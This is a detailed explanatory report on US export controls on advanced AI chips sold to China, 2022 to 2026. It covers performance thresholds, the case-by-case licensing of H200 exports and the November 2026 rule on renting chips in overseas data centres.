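# US export controls on AI chips and models: their use against China, the case for favouring allied democracies, and the evidence on their effects

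## Background: AI chips, who makes them and how US export law reaches them

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how can go abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run advanced AI, and to the machines that make those chips. By late 2026 it had extended the limits to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and, for a time, to AI models themselves. Some proposals pair the limits with easier access for allied democracies. People disagree about whether the controls slow Chinese AI, and much of the disagreement depends on a few facts about hardware and law.

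### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a developer sets by training and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. To produce an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the question and adds up the results. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first built for video games, took over AI work from ordinary processors because they can do a huge number of these simple calculations at once. Nvidia's first dedicated matrix unit, from 2017, could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. The H100, the 2022 chip used as a benchmark in most of the policy debate, has 528 units of a later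 and faster kind.

One chip is still far too few to train a large model. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months, while the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every 17 months. Developers make up the difference by buying more chips and splitting the training run among them. When Nvidia (2022) launched the H100, it projected training times for GPT-3, a 2020 model, on a cluster of about 16,000 chips.

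Serving a finished model to users also takes many chips, partly because the model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory. A chatbot with 530 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 530 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs seven chips, and a popular service runs many copies at once. "Compute" refers to the processing capacity used for both training and serving.

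An AI chip's performance depends on how fast it receives data as well as how fast it does arithmetic. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor in the same package. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that its size and bandwidth double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so memory has become a bottleneck that matters to export policy in its own right.

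AI capability can also cross a border without any chips moving. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, without needing the stronger model's weights.

### From design to data centre

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips sold outside China. AMD has been catching up on raw performance, but Del Sozzo and colleagues find the change too small to threaten Nvidia's position, which rests partly on CUDA, the software that AI programmers already use. China's leading designer is Huawei, with its Ascend series. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful on paper than Huawei's Ascend 910C. But Huawei struggles to make enough of its chips, and its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

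Neither Nvidia nor AMD manufactures its own AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer (or "foundry"), makes Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. SMIC is the nearest Chinese equivalent. Foundries depend on lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Older deep-ultraviolet machines can approach this precision by printing in several passes, but this is slower and wastes more chips. Foundries also need equipment for steps such as etching and depositing thin layers of material, and American and Japanese companies are strong suppliers of it.

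HBM also comes from only a few companies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei relied on them, Samsung most of all. CXMT leads China's effort to make its own HBM.

Finally, server makers mount the chips on boards, typically four or eight to a board, and data-centre operators link the servers into clusters. The links matter nearly as much as the chips. Nvidia's linking system lets up to 256 H100s exchange data at high speed. A data centre can be in almost any country, and a customer can use it over a network without importing anything, which export lawyers call remote access.

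China has a company at each of the main manufacturing steps, but the leading companies are American, Taiwanese, Dutch, South Korean or Japanese. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) describes the United States as "the global leader in semiconductor technology and innovation". That description fits chip design and design software well, but fabrication much less well. A US law that applied only within the United States would not reach most of the supply chain.

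### Licences, lists and country groups

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The chip controls date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered chipmaking as well as advanced chips and supercomputers.

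A company may need a licence because of what it is shipping, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it. The Commerce Control List covers the first case. It gives each item a code, and advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The rules also apply outside the United States. A company may need a licence to send a controlled chip from one foreign country to another ("reexport") or to transfer it to a new owner within the same country.

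The US controls sales of the H100 to China through licensing rather than an outright ban. According to CSIS, exporters need a licence, and officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant can show why its case is different. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for many chip exports to countries outside the embargoed group, provided the buyer has no parent company inside it.

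The choice between these policies can matter more than the list of controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, and the softer policy covered only exports from the United States, after an independent laboratory there had tested the product. The presumption of denial still applied to the same chips exported from anywhere else, according to the law firm Covington's briefing, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

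The embargoed group is Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Its roughly two dozen members include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong, and BIS usually adds Macau by name. Many of the chip rules also apply to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, even when it buys for an office elsewhere.

The Entity List instead names particular companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. Huawei and SMIC are both on it. Companies can restructure to get around such a list. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Huawei sold its Honor business to a government-backed Chinese consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed working with American suppliers.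 CXMT was also not on the list as of September 2025 and could still buy some US chipmaking equipment.

### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so a finished chip could reach a buyer in Shenzhen without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers such shipments by extending the EAR to certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they are made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Anyone shipping such a chip to China then needs a US licence, whatever the seller's nationality.

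BIS made the rule a major tool of chip policy in 2020, when it applied the rule to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. From 2022 it applied the same approach to a class of chips, not just to one customer. In 2024 it extended this to memory chips, so that the controls would cover SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in the changes of November 2026, according to another law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

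This works because American tools are hard to avoid. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal survey from Cambridge University Press, states that every high-end chip in the world has some direct or indirect connection to the United States. A factory that managed without US software and equipment would fall outside the rule, which gives China a reason to build one. Washington also negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to get them to place their own controls on chipmaking machines.

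### How the law measures a chip

BIS needs a number that separates an AI chip from a processor for, say, a laptop. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each such step as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the number of bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

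For the H100 there is one trap. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the main version, but with an asterisk. The figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic when half the numbers are zero, and the legal formula leaves the shortcut out. Without it the values are half as large, as the University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page confirms. So the speed that counts is 1,979 trillion, and

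TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits, the chip runs half as fast but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP is the same. The measure multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer can't escape it by quoting a different format. One of the main control thresholds is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

Chipmakers could get around a ceiling on TPP alone by selling several small chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (strictly, the area of the logic made with modern, non-planar transistors). The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. A data-centre chip of the same design but one-fifth the size would have a TPP of about 3,166, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density. It would still fall in the strictest category, which also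 covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

Neither number measures memory, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider a gap because so much AI work depends on memory. For example, Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has fewer processing cores than the H100 but keeps fast HBM, which makes it better suited to serving models than its TPP would suggest. BIS controls HBM separately, based on bandwidth per square millimetre, but that control applies only to memory sold by itself, not to memory already packaged with an AI processor.

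### What officials want the controls to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put the military reason for the controls first. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all three.

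This leads easily to the broader aim of slowing China's frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. The same chips can train chatbots and targeting systems, and the armed forces draw on commercial technology under what Washington calls China's "military-civil fusion" policy. BIS tends to describe the broader aim in military terms, but outside observers state it more directly. The Congressional Research Service writes of "slowing China's development of competitive capabilities", and Morrison Foerster describes a long effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models, including civilian ones.

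Officials also want to preserve the American lead in the technology. The 2018 statute treats that lead as a national security matter, and BIS wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to undermine it. This aim can conflict with the other two, because chip companies fund their research from sales. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026), saying that licensed sales there "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced both tighter limits on rented chips and a commitment to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial use.

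## The limits on selling chips to China, 2022 to 2026

BIS has rewritten the limits on chip sales to China several times since 2022, and for the first three years Nvidia usually responded with a chip that fell just within them. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and share the same basic silicon. They differ mostly because the rules limited different aspects of performance when Nvidia designed each one.

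### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The first limits came in August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the A100, the company's main AI chip at the time, or the H100, which was about to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a general rule on 7 October. According to a BIS press release, the limits on chipmaking equipment applied at once, those on Americans helping certain Chinese chip factories from 12 October, and those on AI chips from 21 October.

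A chip needed a licence only if its TPP, as BIS later named the measure, was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600, so both thresholds were evidently based on it. The requirement applied only to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a table of the new entries by the law firm Arent Fox.

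BIS also set up a category with far lower thresholds, which Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* gives as 8 trillion operations a second or a link speed of 150 gigabytes a second. Companies could still sell these chips to ordinary Chinese customers, but they needed a licence if the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer.

The rule covered only chips that met both main conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that failed one. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which followed in 2023, kept the H100's full TPP but cut its link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

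Link speed matters most in training, where each chip does part of the job and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. Slower links leave chips idle for longer. But engineers can schedule much of the exchange to run while the chips are still calculating, and a model small enough to run on one chip doesn't use the links at all. The H800's 56% cut in link speed therefore reduced the chip's performance by much less than 56%.

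### October 2023: arithmetic and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published a replacement rule on 25 October 2023, effective from 17 November. For Nvidia's main data-centre chips the government did not wait that long, and told the company on 23 October that the licence requirement applied immediately. BIS dropped the link-speed condition. In its place it used TPP together with performance density, and sorted data-centre chips into two bands:

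- **Upper band:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Lower band:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Licence applications to sell upper-band chips to China faced a presumption of denial. Sellers of lower-band chips could often notify BIS in advance and ship if the agency did not object. The A800 and H800 were both in the upper band because Nvidia had not reduced their computing performance.

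Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both bands. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

which is 32 points short of the lower band's 2,400. It could still have qualified through density, where the line for a chip of its TPP is 3.2. But Nvidia built the H20 on the same 814-square-millimetre silicon as the H100 and disabled most of the arithmetic. The unused area still counts in the formula, so the density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. A smaller chip with the same speed would have needed a licence.

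The rule also covered one gaming product, the RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers. Its TPP is about 5,300, and the rule covers cards above 4,800 even if nobody markets them for data centres. Nvidia soon sold a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, in China.

### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, tools and foundries

The chip thresholds restrict which finished chips China can buy. BIS also restricted components and machines to limit what China could build for itself. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking tool and three kinds of software, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List.

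A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit. An HBM3 stack, the kind in an H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre. Samsung could no longer sell Huawei separate HBM3 stacks, but Nvidia could still sell a Chinese company an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of HBM3, because the control doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor.

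In January 2025, the same month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, BIS issued a due diligence rule for chip foundries. It did so after investigators found that Huawei's Ascend chips contained silicon TSMC had made for a Chinese design company. A foundry works from a circuit layout and an order form, so it often can't tell who will finally use the product. The rule therefore requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a process of "16/14 nanometres" or finer is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise.

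The presumption no longer applies if the chip's designer is a company BIS trusts. It also no longer applies if the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry packages the chip itself outside the embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company does so. For products without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. By comparison, the H100 has 80 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate the count from the chip's area and manufacturing process, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's account of what the chip does.

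### Why the H20 served models better than it trained them

By early 2025 the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy without a licence. Its TPP was 15% of the H100's, but its memory was faster. The table compares it with the rest of the Hopper family and with two later Nvidia chips: the Blackwell-generation B300, from 2025, and Rubin, which Nvidia had begun shipping by November 2026.

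| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Legal status for China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 | Needs a licence; slow enough for case-by-case review |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | Needs a licence; slow enough for case-by-case review, but a cap tied to US sales probably leaves no room |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Below the 2023 thresholds; needs a licence under a government letter of April 2025 |
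| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 22,000 | 3,600 | Presumption of denial |

*Figures are for the main data-centre version of each chip, without the sparsity shortcut. Rubin's are the specifications Nvidia announced in January 2026.*

Memory bandwidth can matter more than TPP when a chatbot answers a single user. The chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory and do about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, 140 billion operations at 296 trillion a second, takes less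 than half a millisecond. An H100 does the arithmetic nearly seven times faster but takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights. For a single user, the H20 is therefore about a fifth faster than the H100, and the H200, which reads the weights in 14.6 milliseconds, is faster than either.

Operators improve on this by serving many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to everyone's next token, so adding users increases the arithmetic but not the time spent reading weights. On these peak figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300, a difference that matters for a busy service. But long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must also read each user's stored conversation from memory.

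Training speed, by contrast, depends mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic. A developer processes a huge batch of text at once, often millions of tokens, so the chip uses every weight it reads in thousands of calculations. An H20 takes about 6.7 times as long as an H100 to do the same work. Matching 10,000 H100s would therefore take around 67,000 H20s, not counting the extra electricity and the difficulty of coordinating so many chips.

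Training and serving AI models have become more alike since BIS wrote the 2023 rule. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating those answers takes the same kind of computation as serving users. A chip with low TPP and high bandwidth can do that part of training, so a threshold based on TPP alone misses more hardware useful for training than it did in 2023.

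### The reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration addressed this gap, again by letter, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on chips it could no longer sell. BIS did not change the published thresholds, which still did not cover the H20.

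The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August it began granting them on the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay it 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the payment into effect. Such a regulation would have been hard to write, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia sold few H20s under the arrangement because the Chinese government discouraged companies in China from buying them.

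On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP and faster memory, making it strong for both training and serving. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected within days in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Moolenaar (2025) expressed "serious concerns" about giving China potentially millions of chips generations ahead of its own, and asked for the analysis behind the decision by 15 January 2026, the day the new rule took effect.

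### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, for export from the United States to users in China or Macau. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

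To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a long list of things, and without the certificate the application goes back to a presumption of denial. The main conditions are these:

- **US customers first.** The exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- **The 50% cap.** Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers of the same product.
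- **Testing.** An independent laboratory, with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal, must confirm the chip's specifications on American soil before each shipment leaves.
- **Customer screening.** The buyer must describe how it checks its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **No military use.** Neither the buyer nor anyone using the chips remotely may be a military or military-intelligence user, as the regulations define those terms.

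BIS describes the cap in its introduction as a share of units shipped, but the binding text uses aggregate TPP. The two measures give nearly the same limit for a single product. The período matters more, because the cap counts shipments from the day the product first shipped to American customers until the day of the application. An older chip with a long sales record in the United States therefore has a large allowance. If an exporter had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

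The cap also makes it hard to sell new chips designed for China alone to fit the thresholds, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so a chip with no American sales could not be sold to China. The summary of the rule adds that the product must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

The conditions on use are harder to enforce than the limits on performance. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and may do so by testing a sample from each batch. To find out who uses the chip once it is in China, BIS depends largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the American exporter, although the agency says it will check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

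One condition looks especially hard to reconcile with how Chinese companies work. A buyer that rents out computing may not pass model weights trained on the chips to any user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing open-weight models it had trained on licensed H200s, because anyone can download them. Alibaba and Tencent both run large clouds and publish open-weight models.

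### How the government collects its share

The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that the government would take up to 25% of the revenue from the sales. The government used an import tariff to do this, and BIS's January rule does not mention a payment. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow class of advanced chips, with performance limits that closely fit the H200 and the MI325X, and exempted chips meant for use in American data centres.

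TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the United States can collect an import tariff on them only if they pass through the country on their way to China. This helps to explain why the January rule covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there. The importer pays the duty when the chips arrive from Taiwan, and a laboratory takes samples before the chips go on to China. This route avoids the constitutional problem raised by the 15% arrangement, since the government is taxing an import rather than an export. It also gives the Treasury a financial interest in approving sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds.

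### How large a gap the thresholds leave

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that, under the earlier controls, the best Nvidia chip was 23.6 times as powerful as the best one outside the controls. They find that the new policy could shrink this gap to 3.54 times.

Dividing the B300's TPP in the table (56,000) by the H20's (2,368) and the H200's (15,832) gives both ratios. If that is the basis of the comparison, it counts the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, which is especially fast and which Hopper chips don't support. At 16 bits, which all three chips support, the B300 is about 15 times as fast as the H20 and about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. Its memory bandwidth is only 2 times the H20's and 1.7 times the H200's. So the old thresholds left a very large gap for training and a small one for serving, and allowing the H200 closed most of the training gap.

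I would qualify the 3.54 in two ways.

The figure of 3.54 also goes out of date quickly, because BIS fixed the ceiling while Nvidia's chips keep improving. Rubin has nearly 9 times the H200's TPP and more than 4 times its bandwidth. A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the number of chips China receives matters as much as their speed.

### Licences granted and chips delivered

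BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

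*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and covered AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so the total for the H200 alone must be lower. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that its January rule imposes significant extra security requirements. The Pentagon's list is separate from the export regulations' definition of a military user, so the approvals did not necessarily break the rule. But *U.S. Commerce Department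 Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* gives some support to McGuire's doubt, as three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

Far fewer chips arrived. In May 2026, Reuters found that about ten companies had clearance but none had received a delivery. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by August.

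Part of the delay came from Beijing, which wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would still have customers. But under US policy, chips for a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. Hong Kong satisfied both governments because it lies outside the mainland's customs border but counts as part of China under the US rules. Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship the chips there.

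Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the revenue would correspond to about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. The true figure could easily be a third higher or lower, and this estimate excludes AMD's deliveries.

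By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite holding licences. In its forecast for the following quarter, it assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The best estimate for early December is therefore that BIS had licensed several hundred thousand H200s and Nvidia had delivered about 100,000 or fewer.

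### A limit from Congress

All the changes since 2022 have come from the executive branch, which can reverse them as quickly as it made them. Congress may now write part of the policy into law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The government could keep licensing the H200, which is a generation older, case by case. By 8 December the House's text of the defence bill included all three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

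## The limits on renting chips in other countries

Limits on shipping chips do not stop companies from renting them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could use the same chip remotely in a Malaysian data centre, and under BIS's long-standing reading of the law, nobody needed a licence for this.

### Why renting fell outside the earlier rules

The export regulations apply only when somebody sends a chip, software or technical knowledge abroad. A company that rents a chip sends in its data and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying cloud computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

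In 2023, BIS began requiring sellers to get a licence if they knew that advanced chips were destined for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. A Chinese cloud company therefore could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the Chinese company.

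Some of these rentals were large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tencent secured 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider, in contracts worth $1.2 billion, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*.

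The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have ended most of this renting. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* found that Chinese companies would have been able to rent far fewer chips, and only through middlemen who used the rule's exceptions and quotas. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for the next 18 months.

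### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS filed a new rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, which binds companies before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice.

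A new section of the regulations, 744.24, limits renting. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

The government controls a chip according to what someone will do with it and has not redefined renting as an export. Wiley's lawyers therefore read the rule as narrowing the 2009 position without overturning it. The regulations also treat a change in a chip's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so an operator that bought chips for local customers and later signs a large Chinese tenant needs a licence too. Morrison Foerster adds that the operator needs one even if it had no part in the original sale.

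In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding something out, such as who a data centre's tenants are. The new rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them.

The rule classifies customers by where their parent company is headquartered, as in 2023. It therefore treats a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance as Chinese, but not the Shanghai office of an American bank.

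Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant's computing over several buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

Under the *de minimis* rule, American parts normally don't bring a foreign-made product under US export law if they make up a small enough share of its value. This exception doesn't apply to servers containing controlled American chips, so a company can't avoid the controls by building the chips into a foreign server.

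Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

The rules also exempt recommendation systems in online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This matters to a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. The exemption also makes compliance harder to check, because the same chips can be used to rank videos and to train language models.

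The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to overcome the presumption that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip, with the effect depending on where the chip's designer is based. Finally, it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

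The threshold is equivalent to 214 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have a TPP of about 56,000 each. That is roughly three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. For Rubin, which has a TPP of about 140,000, the threshold is equivalent to 86 chips. The number will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

The same allowance also yields less useful work with the newer chips. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, 214 B300s do the work of only about 490 H100s, because so much of the B300's TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

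The next table compares the threshold with two known rentals and three training clusters. It assumes that the rented Blackwell chips were B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each.

| Chips | Total TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's cluster for its V3 model, 2024: 2,048 H800s | 32 | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia: 2,300 Blackwells | 83 | 7 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1, 2024: about 16,000 H100s | 253 | 21 |
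| Tencent's contracts with Datasection: 15,000 Blackwells | 540 | 45 |
| xAI's Colossus cluster, late 2024: about 100,000 H100s | 1,583 | 132 |

A cluster under the threshold is thus less than 1% of the size of a leading American one from two years ago, and the largest have grown a good deal since. Such a cluster can still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. On 757 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, that would take about five months instead of two, if the smaller cluster ran as efficiently. This estimate excludes the experiments before the final run, and V3 is now an old model.

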